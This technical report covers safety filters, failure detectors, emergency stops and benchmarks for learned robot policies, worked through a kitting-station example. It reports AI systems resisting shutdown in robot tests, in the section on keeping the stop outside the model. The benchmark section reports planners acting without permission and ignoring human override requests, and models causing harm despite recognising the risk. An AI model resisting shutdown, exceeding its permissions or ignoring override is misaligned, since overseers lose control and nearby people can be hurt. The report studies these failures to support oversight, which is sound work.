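The language-conditioned filter used a different simulator and a simple controller in place of a VLA, so its results are not directly comparable with the others, but they are still poor. On the wiping task, it prevented few collisions and almost stopped the robot from working. Poor vision explains only some of the collisions, because a version that received the exact position of every object still collided in 48% of wiping runs. Filters trained separately for each obstacle collided in only 18% with the same information.

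The filter's behaviour depended on the sentence it received. When the controller steered towards one of two objects in the block-moving task, the robot touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from training, it touched the forbidden one in 52% of runs. A robot that picks up unplanned tools and parts would often encounter unfamiliar objects.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether eleven general-purpose models could detect from images when a robot had broken a rule. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations, and several labelled nearly every scene safe. Newer models such as ER 2 may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would miss many violations.

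### Recoveries that need contact

Collision filters treat contact as failure, but most of the recoveries in the tester's catalogue depend on contact. To wedge a washer, the robot has to press it against the fixture. To clear a bracket that has fallen across the tray, it has to touch a part that is not its current target. A filter that keeps the gripper away from everything except the target prevents both recoveries. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) likewise warns that overly conservative collision avoidance can rule out useful physical interaction.

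A filter that prevents collisions needs an exception even for ordinary picking, because a part lying on a table is already in contact with something. In *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the filter protects the whole arm and the object it holds, and in the hardware tests the software removes the pick-up and placement targets from its map of obstacles. In simulation, the filter reduced π0.5's collisions from 76.9% to 8.8%, but success on one group of tasks fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some attempts failed because the policy, pushed off its path, tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. The policy had presumably mistaken that object for its target, so the filter was right to block it, but the filter would also block a robot trying to clear away a fallen bracket.

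One solution is to list which things may touch. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for checking recorded runs, allows contact between the robot and the object it is handling, and between that object and the place where it belongs. It forbids most other contact and ignores force. A robot following such a list could ram a washer into the correct fixture but could not rest it gently against the neighbouring one.

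*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter with more specific permissions. A person guides a humanoid's arm towards one of two neighbouring switches, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the other. In a simulated push-button task, the filter also limited contact to a permitted region of the target and restricted the direction of movement in each phase. All nine runs with the filter finished safely, compared with five of nine without it. This works because a person has selected the target and the phases are known in advance, which is not the case when a robot improvises a recovery.

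The attention-guided filter avoids that problem by taking the target from the policy, but this makes the filter less independent. If the policy heads for the fixture to wedge a part, the filter may exempt the fixture whether the part is a steel washer or painted trim. If the policy mistakes a gloved hand for a part, the filter might exempt the hand. The signal is also weaker when it matters most, since in 80 recorded runs the attention head tended to focus less on the target early in the runs that later failed. An operator using this method should always keep people on the list of obstacles, whatever the policy attends to.

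A filter can also allow contact but limit how hard it is. The one by Römer and colleagues lets the gripper touch a hand during a handover if the gripper's kinetic energy is below 0.265 joules, or 0.014 joules if the hand could be trapped. *PaCo-VLA* (2026) applies limits on compliance, energy and force to a VLA's proposals. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) notes that filters can keep contact forces within allowed limits, especially when a robot goes from moving freely to touching something.

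The barrier condition works for force in much the same way as for distance. Take the kitting station's light limit of 20 N and let $h = 20 - F$, where $F$ is the measured force. If something rigid has stopped the gripper and the controller's stiffness is 500 N/m, the force rises by 500 N for every metre that the target position moves ahead. The target may therefore advance at no more than

$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(20 - F)}{500}$$

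With $\alpha = 2$, the maximum speed is 8 cm/s at first touch, 2 cm/s at 15 N and zero at 20 N. The robot can brace a washer but cannot keep pushing harder. Like the station's other force limits, this one does not cover the first force peak of an impact.

The station needs both a force limit and a rule about which parts may touch the fixture, since a force limit alone would let the robot press painted trim into the slit at 20 N. After a lost grip, the filter could allow contact between a steel washer and the fixture for up to three tries, at no more than 20 N, while still forbidding it for trim. This would require identifying the part in the gripper, and a record of the last bin visited is no longer reliable once the robot has put down the part from that bin and picked up another.

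### What a correction does to the policy

A filter can prevent a collision and still cause the task to fail. *VLSA* reports that its layer sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the policy's training data. The policy then behaved erratically and could not get back to its task. The latent filter that stopped the bag from spilling also sometimes pushed its policy into unfamiliar situations.

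Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found that the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% with a filter that covered the gripper, wrist and forearm. Many of those runs would otherwise have ended in a collision, so overall task success hardly changed. Agarwal notes that the policy does not observe the filter's corrections until its next action chunk, which makes it harder to recover when it needs a new plan.

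When a robot improvises, filtering its movements could create a loop. The filter pushes the arm into an unfamiliar position, and the policy responds with a movement nobody has seen, which may need correcting in turn. A tester who catalogues improvised behaviour with the filter off would miss the responses that the filter provokes, so the trials should include the filter the station will use.

Römer and colleagues' filter avoids unfamiliar positions by slowing or stopping the arm along the path the policy chose, never pushing it off that path. They compared it with a barrier filter on a real task in which the robot sorted red blocks while a person took green ones from the same table. Over 30 runs, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with the braking filter and 43% with the barrier filter. Without any filter it succeeded 77% of the time, but it broke the safety constraint at some point in every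 run.

The policy in these tests received images and joint positions but no velocities, so that slowing the robot would not itself give the policy unfamiliar inputs. Braking also works only if the obstacle eventually moves, as a worker's hand usually does. If a bracket lay across the path, the robot would wait until somebody came to move it.

A filter can suggest a way round obstacles that stay put. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the action chunk to predict where the policy will move the gripper. If an obstacle blocks the path, the software compares a route to the left with one to the right, and guides the gripper past the obstacle and back to its original path. The barrier condition applies throughout. The idea is sound, but the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose only from 47.2% with the *VLSA*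 layer to 49.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

It therefore seems better to brake for people and reroute around objects. The robot at the kitting station could do both, braking when the scanner detects the worker.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The safety guarantee applies only to the filter's model of the scene, which may differ from the real one. The proof in *VLSA* assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely, but the vision-language model sometimes misidentifies the obstacle. To remove stray measurements, the software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which can make the object look smaller than it is. The proof covers only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock something over. Agarwal found that guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to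 25.2%.

Agarwal also measured how much protection the filter loses when the model has the obstacle in the wrong place. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the modelled obstacle was shifted by 25 mm, and 73% at 50 mm. When the real obstacle moved 50 mm and the model was not updated, it kept only 28%. A part that rolls a few centimetres after a mishap therefore appears more dangerous than a steady measurement error of the same size.

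The guarantee in Agarwal requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements and conditions that the robot can always satisfy. The working system can't count on any of these, so the paper presents its drop in collisions as an experimental result. If no movement satisfies the conditions, the program carries out the policy's original movement. Operators should ask any supplier what their filter does in that case, because a filter that lets the original movement through when it can't find a safe one offers the least protection when the danger is greatest. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

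The filter can also miss collisions involving an object in the gripper. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of their model, collisions rose from 8.8% to 23.3%. Their proof for held objects assumes that the object stays fixed in the gripper. On the real arm, the software pads the modelled shape to allow for some movement, but a larger slip can move the object outside the padded shape. Many improvised recoveries begin with such a slip. The filter should therefore enlarge the modelled shape as soon as the grip changes, or the robot should slow down until a camera has measured the object again.

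Finally, a filter enforces only the constraints written into it. Unless these include the ban on opening the gripper over a stock bin, the filter would let the robot gently return a rejected washer to stock.

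## Detecting trouble, stopping and handing over to a person

Suppose a bracket jams halfway into its slot at the kitting station. The robot rocks it back and forth, staying under 20 N and touching nothing it shouldn't, so neither the force limit nor the safety filter stops it. The system has to detect the trouble, decide on a response, bring the robot to a safe state, hand control to a person, and resume. A safe state is one the robot can reach and hold without causing harm, and standing still does not always qualify. There is plenty of time for these steps when a bracket jams, but very little when the gripper is heading for a worker's hand.

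### Signs that a policy is failing

A failure detector computes a score while the policy runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One warning sign is a policy that keeps changing its plan. When a robot carries out only part of an action chunk, the leftover movements overlap with the start of the next chunk. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, measure how far the two disagree:

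$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\| a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{\,j} \big\|$$

Here $K$ is the number of movements the robot carried out from the old chunk, and $M$ is the number of overlapping movements compared. If the old chunk would have moved the washer left and the new one moves it right, $c_t$ is large. The size of the movements also helps, since very small ones may mean that the robot has frozen and very large ones may mean that it is flailing.

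A robot can also repeat the same useless movement smoothly, with chunks that agree perfectly. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore combines a check for erratic actions with a vision-language model that assesses whether the actions are solving the task. The second check is suited to failures like the rocking bracket. However, raising an alarm when either check detects a problem can increase false alarms.

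Other detectors look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing the camera images or the policy's internal activations with those from earlier runs. A detector can also assess a movement before the robot makes it. *ReAP* (2026) uses one model to estimate from the current image whether the robot is already in trouble. A second model estimates the risk of carrying out the start of the proposed chunk, and only this one can give a warning before a harmful contact.

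### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network attached to a VLA's internal activations. It adds about a tenth of a millisecond to each chunk on a graphics processor. The researchers trained it only on the moments leading up to each failure, because later moments show what a failed run looks like rather than what precedes one. Labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure lowered the network's score for early detection by about a quarter in the larger of two simulated benchmarks, but made little difference on average in the smaller one.

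The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection. The calibration then either finds a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence or declines to give one. With limits of 20% false alarms and 35% early detection, it found a threshold in 7 of 14 simulated experiments, with these average results:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected at or before their onset | 58.1% | 37.0% |
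| Successful runs with a false alarm | 10.4% | 15.5% |

When the researchers lowered the false-alarm limit to 10%, the calibration declined in all 14 experiments. A supplier who promises a false-alarm rate below 10% should have to show the data.

The detector did worse on a real arm, scoring 47.6 out of 100 for early detection on familiar tasks and 25.8 on new ones. The score is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random alarms would score about 20. The estimates are noisy because each experiment had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration.

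*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a detector that, in one setting, caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. However, its alarms typically came 10 steps after the failure began, which is half a second at 20 steps a second. The study also counts an alarm as early even if it comes at the moment of failure, so the detection rates do not show how much time anyone would have to react.

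The two papers also differ on how they treat alarms that come before a failure begins. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* presents them as a drawback of a faster monitor, where they made up 29% to 38% of alarms, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues count them as successes. An early alarm may be a real forecast or a lucky guess, and guesses are often right in a benchmark where 58% of the runs fail.

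Failures are much rarer at a working station, which changes what an alarm means. If $r$ is the share of runs that fail, $T$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,T}{r\,T + (1-r)\,F}$$

Based on the figures for familiar tasks, 89% of the detector's alarms would be right when 58% of runs fail. At the kitting station, 20 of the day's 1,000 trays have a mishap. Even if all 20 would fail without help, the detector would give 12 early warnings and 102 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in ten would be right.

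*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds that the usual guarantee on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. A new batch of brackets or a change in the lighting could raise the number of false alarms well above 102.

### Telling a useful recovery from a failure

A useful recovery begins with the same signs as a failure. When a washer slips and the robot starts to regrasp it, the new chunk of planned actions conflicts with the old one, progress stops briefly, and the scene looks unfamiliar.

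The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. This avoids false alarms on many runs that look odd but succeed, and the detector still predicted 91% of failures. An improvised regrasp would probably not trigger an alarm if the policy carried it out decisively. Where failures could endanger people or expensive items, the paper suggests raising an alarm on either sign alone, which would bring back many of the false alarms.

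*RoboCoEvo* (2026) counts a mishap as recovered if the policy later completes the subtask without assistance, so this label can be assigned only in hindsight. A detector can learn to predict that outcome but cannot confirm it during the recovery.

A more serious problem for capability governance is that these detectors are trained to treat success as harmless. Podolinsky and colleagues label every moment of a successful run as normal, and *ReAP* assigns each of those moments a risk of zero. If the robot wedges a painted trim piece into the slit, scratches it and then places it correctly, the detector is trained not to raise an alarm. So a detector may learn to predict which recoveries will work, but not which are permitted. The zones, counters and force limits in the station's permission table are needed to identify forbidden recoveries.

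The tester could run the detector on recordings of the 200 disturbed trials in the catalogue, where behaviour is already labelled wanted, tolerable or forbidden, and count the alarms in each class. This would be a better test because the false-alarm rates above cover all successful runs together, and a detector with a low overall rate could still interrupt most of the useful recoveries.

### Choosing a response

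A detector whose alarms are wrong nine times in ten should trigger a response that causes little expense or delay. If each of the station's 114 daily alarms called a person at €3, the false ones would cost over €300 a day. Slowing the robot for ten seconds per alarm would lose at most 19 minutes a day. Alarms from simple, reliable sensors can justify stronger responses.

| Trigger | Response | Who lets the robot resume |
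|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the failure detector | Limit speed to 0.11 m/s and force to 20 N for ten seconds | Nobody needs to |
| Third failed regrasp | Set the part down, withdraw and call a person | Worker or remote operator |
| Person inside the protected distance | Brake and hold position | Automatic, once the area is clear |
| Unexpected force near a bin or tray | Stop, open the gripper and let the arm yield to a push | Worker at the station |
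| Stop button, or no signal from the policy's computer | Brake, then cut the power | Worker, after looking at the station |

Podolinsky and colleagues also trained their network to predict the type of failure, such as a failed grasp or a wrong target. They suggest responding to the riskiest of its three best guesses. On new simulated tasks, those three guesses included the right type 56% to 60% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for always naming the most common types. That is accurate enough to tell an operator what to check first, but not to decide whether to brake.

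### How far the robot travels before it stops

Once something has triggered a stop, the gripper covers some distance during the delay $t_d$ and some while braking at deceleration $a$:

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the gripper travels 0.05 m before braking starts and 0.0625 m while braking, or about 0.11 m in total. If the robot carries out a two-second action chunk with no checks during it, the gripper can travel a metre before the policy receives a new image. The table uses the same speed and braking, and its delays for people are illustrative.

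| What triggers the stop | Delay | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller with its own sensor | 0.1 s | 0.11 m |
| Failure detector that alarms half a second late | 0.6 s | 0.36 m |
| Worker with a hand on the stop button | 1 s | 0.56 m |
| Remote operator already watching the video | 1.5 s | 0.81 m |
| Policy that looks again only after a two-second chunk | 2 s | 1.06 m |

Even a fast stop can come too late. *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of fast lifting and placing, describes a critical moment after which an emergency stop cannot prevent failure because of inertia and contact dynamics. If a hand appears 8 cm from the kitting robot's gripper, the safety controller's stop only slows the gripper to 0.36 m/s by the time they touch, over twice the 0.15 m/s limit calculated earlier for a trapped hand with a 2 kg load. The gripper therefore still has to move slowly near bins and trays,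 however good the stop is.

Replanning more often shortens the time a robot acts without looking, but it can make the policy worse. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a simulated humanoid that succeeded in roughly 30% of navigation tasks when it replanned at every step and averaged the overlapping predictions. Its success rate rose to 100% when it committed to 50 actions, about two seconds of movement, before looking again.

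The student's explanation is that the policy had no memory of what it had been doing, so halfway through a doorway it might treat the door as still closed, try to open it again and cause a collision. The account does not give the number of trials. The change also removed both the averaging and the frequent replanning, so the result does not show how much each contributed. A policy with a memory, such as GEN-1.5, may not need to commit to each plan for so long.

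A robot can commit to a two-second chunk of actions and still stop quickly if a safety controller checks the sensors every few milliseconds and can interrupt the chunk at any point. An interruption discards the rest of the plan, which reduces task success somewhat, but this happens only when there is a reason to stop.

### Stop categories and the danger of halting

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

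| Category | Power to the motors | Main weakness for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Nothing controls the motion while the robot comes to rest |
| 1 | Kept on for braking, then cut | The drives must work until the robot has stopped |
| 2 | Kept on after the stop | The robot may go on pressing against whatever it touches |

Any of these can cause harm in the wrong situation. When the power goes off, the brakes on many arms lock and hold the arm up, but a vacuum gripper without a reserve drops what it is holding. If the kitting robot drops the 10 kg casting from 80 cm, the casting lands with 78 joules of energy, 50 times the limit for a brief impact on the chest.

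If a gripper has closed on a worker's hand, a category 2 stop leaves the power on and the gripper keeps squeezing. A category 0 stop cuts the power but may not free the hand either, since some grippers stay closed without power and the locked arm keeps the worker from pulling away. Opening the gripper at every stop would free the hand, but it would also drop any casting the gripper was carrying.

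The safe state therefore depends on what the robot is doing, and the station can select it using the gripper's position. Hands get trapped near bins, trays and fixtures, where a released part falls only a few centimetres, so a stop there should open the gripper. In open space, the gripper should stay closed. The casting is an exception because even a short drop could crush fingers. The robot can hold it until a worker, supporting its weight, opens the gripper with a manual release.

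Two-legged robots are the hardest to stop safely because they need power to stay upright. ISO is still drafting a safety standard for robots that balance this way.

### Agility's Digit 5

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, explains in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation of its robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell over when communication with the controller failed.

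Later versions of Digit have an onboard safety controller that can intervene if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. They also have a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting power, including when it loses communication. According to The Robot Report, the controller's safety functions meet Performance Level d, the second-highest of five reliability levels for machinery. That level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Agility Robotics still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

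Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, adds that it can take evasive action and has an independent safety controller. Early access begins in mid-2027.

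Stopping is the quickest of the three responses, but the robot still has to balance. Stepping aside makes room for a person who keeps walking, but the robot has to find free floor and could move closer to somebody else. Sitting takes longest but presumably leaves the robot stable enough to cut its power, so it is the best for waiting.

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg (284 pounds) and stands nearly 1.8 m tall. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 80 cm would release about 1,000 joules. The falling robot could hit someone standing 1.5 m away even if its arms can't reach that far, so the protected distance has to include the robot's height. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

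Agility Robotics also describes its goal more narrowly than the headlines do. It defines "cooperative safety" as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance" without barriers, which does not include handing somebody a part. The robot detects people with AI running on an onboard NVIDIA computer. Even if the safety controller is independent of the model that plans the work, it can fail to react because the detector missed someone. The company says such detectors need measurable performance, but gives neither a rate of missed people nor a stopping distance for Digit 5. A buyer should ask for both, measured with the robot carrying its full 23 kg load.

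*Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) also describes a handheld safety pendant, developed with FORT Robotics, that lets a person stop Digit 5 immediately. This protects against trouble that the robot's own sensors miss, if somebody notices it in time.

### What a person can do in the time available

A person can do nothing useful within half a second. Someone already watching can press a stop button in about a second. FORT Robotics (2026) sells a wearable wireless button, so the wearer doesn't have to walk to a fixed one. A person with a few seconds can guide the policy with short commands, as in the experiments with steerable policies. Taking over the arm takes longer, because the operator first has to work out what has happened.

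Along with live video, a remote operator should therefore receive the last ten seconds of footage, the reason for the alarm, the identity of the part in the gripper and the current contact force. These would answer most of the operator's likely questions. Force is especially important because the operator cannot feel it remotely. The safety controller should keep the station's force and speed limits in place during remote control. If the operator's correction reaches the arm half a second after an event, a gripper moving at 0.11 m/s will have travelled 5.5 cm. That is acceptable for lifting a jammed bracket but not for working beside someone's fingers.

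The operator may also be busy. Suppose one person covers ten stations, each making 20 three-minute calls a day. Those calls would take ten hours of a 16-hour day, so the operator would already be busy when more than 60% of new calls came in. The robot therefore has to be able to hold its safe state for several minutes. It also has to do this without a network connection, as Agility's falling robot showed.

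Handing over to another model is faster than handing over to a person. *AEGIS* (2026) monitors the internal activations of a policy that needs little compute, and uses a warning from them to switch control to a stronger, separate policy in the middle of a task. It cautions that "accurate prediction does not imply effective prevention", and measures recoveries separately. Switching policies is a sensible way to reduce calls about jammed parts, but it adds much less protection for people, because both policies may misread the same unfamiliar scene.

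### Resuming

Releasing the stop button should allow a restart but never cause one. The software also has to discard the rest of the old action chunk. Otherwise the arm may jump towards a target that made sense before the worker moved the bracket.

After detecting an anomaly, the robot needs to be in a situation its policy can handle. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot reaching for a door handle either waited four to five seconds, in case an obstruction went away, or returned to a starting position from which the policy was known to work. In runs with deliberate disturbances, success rose from 0% to 75% in 20 trials. Waiting was usually not enough, and returning to a known position, as in the *RaC* study, worked considerably more often.

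Some of the door robot's recoveries were unnecessary, because its own movement blurred the camera images and set off false alarms. At the kitting station, each unnecessary return would take a few seconds and bring the robot through the space near the worker one more time, so it should return at the slow speed.

A model with a memory might also treat an operator's correction as a demonstration and repeat it later with a different part. GEN-1.5 might do this because it can pick up a task from a single demonstration held in its memory. Nobody has published a test of this risk. Until somebody does, clearing the memory before each restart is a simple precaution. The operator can still add the correction to the training data if the process engineer approves it.

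### Keeping the stop outside the model

Language models have sometimes resisted shutdown in robot tests, even when instructed to allow it, which is one reason not to send a stop command through the model. The more ordinary reasons are that the computer running the model may crash, the command may have to wait for the next action chunk, or the policy may fail to follow it in mid-movement, as often happened in the *ReSteer* experiments.

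The stop button and the scanner should therefore connect to a safety controller that acts directly on the brakes and the motor power. The software can notify the policy afterwards so that the policy does not continue an outdated plan. Neither the policy nor a supervising model should be able to change the safety controller's limits, delay a stop or reset one.

An engineer can check this at the station. With nobody nearby, the engineer replaces the policy with a program that commands the highest speed towards a target beyond the braking point, presses the stop button and measures how far the arm travels. The engineer repeats the test, unplugging the policy's computer in mid-movement. If the arm travels farther than the calculated distance in either test, the stop depends on something it shouldn't.

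The rule is harder to apply to a biped, because it needs its balance controller to sit down safely, and on a robot like Helix 02 that controller is a neural network. The safety controller can give the robot a fixed time, perhaps two seconds, to reach a stable posture, then cut the power even if it hasn't reached one. The robot may still fall, so people have to be far enough away that it can't hit them.

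## Testing the whole system before release and after each update

A filter and a stop can each pass their own tests and still cause harm together. Suppose a worker reaches into a bin at the kitting station, and the filter lifts the gripper 30 cm to clear the worker's hand. If something then triggers a stop, the gripper opens, because the engineer set it to release parts near bins, and a steel bracket falls 30 cm onto the hand. The engineer chose that setting for parts that would fall a few centimetres.

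The tester has to run the policy, filter, force limits and stop together, with the settings they will have in use. After repeating the disturbances from the catalogue of improvised behaviour, the tester introduces a fault into one component at a time, for example by freezing a camera image, shifting the filter's map by 5 cm, giving the controller the wrong load or unplugging the policy's computer. The remaining components should still keep contact within the limits. Without these faults, the tester can't tell whether several safeguards work or only one does.

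### Scoring more than success

A robot can complete its task and still cause damage, for example by scratching a painted trim piece on the way to the tray. In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated tasks with hazards such as hot cookware and fragile objects to measure how often robots succeed unsafely. They set limits on force and distance and sorted every run into one of four outcomes.

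| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

Between 12.5% and 37.5% of the successful runs broke a safety limit, depending on the policy.

A run can also come close to a limit for a long time without breaking it. Lyu and colleagues put a warning margin $\epsilon_k$ around each limit $k$ and count the time steps that the robot spends inside at least one margin:

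$$\text{RET} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k \text{ for some } k\,\big]$$

Here $q_k(s_t)$ is how far the robot is from breaking limit $k$ at time $t$. In one run, the robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time inside a margin or over a limit. Even if a gripper never hits a person's hand, hovering beside it for several seconds creates many chances for a collision.

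For comparing policies, *SafeRelBench* (2026) uses the share of completed runs that were also safe. Suppose two policies for the kitting station each face 1,000 disturbed trials:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Trays completed | 960 | 900 |
| Completed with no forbidden recovery or excessive force | 870 | 891 |
| Share of completed trays that were safe | 90.6% | 99.0% |

Policy A has the higher success rate, but policy B completes more trays safely. An inspector who checked only the finished trays would miss many of A's 90 unsafe runs.

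Measuring peak force requires a fast sensor. The force of an impact on a free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, so a sensor that takes a reading every 10 milliseconds can miss the peak.

The tester should also count how often the filter, the stop or a person intervenes, including in runs that end well. Suppose the filter has to block a dangerous movement six times a day and misses one in 200. One such movement then gets through about every 33 days. If a new policy needs blocking 12 times a day, one gets through about every 17 days, even if the filter and the success rate stay the same.

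### What the main benchmarks test

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 75 simulated tasks in five groups, four physical and one semantic. The researchers trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and ran each physical task ten times, with three training seeds. A forbidden contact or excessive gripper force ends the run as a failure, so a run counts as a success only if it has no such violation. The hardest level uses object orientations, instructions, obstacles and hand poses left out of the training data.

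| Physical task group | π0.5, easiest | π0.5, hardest | OpenVLA-OFT, easiest | OpenVLA-OFT, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a suitable part | 78.7% | 35.3% | 50.0% | 1.3% |
| Working with a simulated person | 84.7% | 83.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Avoiding objects on a table | 58.0% | 56.7% | 65.3% | 40.0% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55.3% | 51.3% | 61.3% | 42.7% |

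π0.5 had the best overall results. Its large drop in grasping is worrying for improvised recovery, because a dropped part often lands in an unfamiliar orientation. Many of the failures involved no collision, since the robots also halted, swung back and forth or picked up the wrong object. Even this stricter kind of success can hide a change in risk. When the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

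The semantic group tests whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction given with a still image, and no robot moves during the test. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of the openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those whose danger was hidden in the context. RynnBrain refused 56% and 36%, respectively.

ASIMOV-2.0 also grades answers instead of movements. Jindal and colleagues built it from injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a rule about the robot's body. The models of September 2025 were good at naming the likely injury in a written scenario but much worse at judging videos. The gap in accuracy was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, it was off by an average of 0.75 seconds.

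A newer benchmark shows that a model's ability to recognise a risk when asked is weak evidence that it will act safely when controlling a robot. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general-purpose models on a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. When only asked about the risk, ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the models controlled the arm, only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of runs. GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing a microwave door with a cat in the way was risky, but when controlling the robot it closed the door and hit the cat. Claude Fable 5.2 judged 93.4% of the hazardous instructions risky and still caused harm in 26.0% of runs. In about half of the harmful runs across all twelve models, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

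Chang and colleagues also tested the π0.5 policy trained on *LIBERO-Safety*. It caused harm in 20.9% of runs, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary π0.5. Training a robot to avoid collisions evidently does little to prevent harms such as putting medicine within a child's reach.

EmbodiedGovBench, by Qin and colleagues, tests whether people can keep a robot under control. Its seven dimensions are unauthorised use of a capability, behaviour under degraded conditions, recovery, validity of the rules in a new setting, safety of upgrades, response to human override and completeness of the audit record. In one worked example, a robot looking for a mug needs a supervisor's approval to open a cabinet. It completes the task even if it opens the cabinet without asking, but it earns a perfect governance score only if it asks first.

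The researchers tested five of the dimensions on four simulated planners in 125 household scenarios:

| Planner | Task success | Governance score (0 to 1) | Permission violations after an upgrade | Override requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues task completion only | 89.6% | 0.58 | 50% | 0% |
| Writes its own control code | 88.0% | 0.64 | 47% | 40% |
| Picks the most feasible action | 89.6% | 0.72 | 28% | 0% |
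| Has explicit governance checks | 69.6% | 0.94 | 0% | 100% |

The first three planners look almost identical on task success alone. The governed planner completed fewer tasks, partly because it stopped when a person told it to.

These results are weak evidence about improvised recovery, however, because all four planners scored almost 1.0 on it, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios did not test it hard enough. None of the planners was a VLA, and the benchmark does not measure contact force. The researchers also wrote the rules that define a correct response, and nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in use.

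Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a supervising model refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for help. It also measures whether the model can predict if a task is possible, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, makes the fair point that such a test does not cover what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

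### What simulation leaves out

Benchmark designers can include only hazards that their simulator can represent. Chang and colleagues began with 57 kinds of household hazard and kept 17. They dropped some because a robot arm could not cause them, and others because the simulator treats objects as rigid and does not model their temperature, contents or damage. They count harm when objects end up in a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Such a simulator would not register a scratch on painted trim.

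Cui and colleagues list similar gaps in their own benchmark. The simulator only approximates friction, contact and soft materials, the simulated people behave predictably, and the images lack some of the glare and motion blur of real cameras. Their real-robot test is a demonstration in which an arm moves a bowl past a fragile bottle. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks for robots remain concentrated in simulated households, so even fewer tests are relevant to factories.

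The gap matters most for questions about contact, such as whether a wedged washer slips or jams, because a small error in simulated friction can greatly change the peak force.

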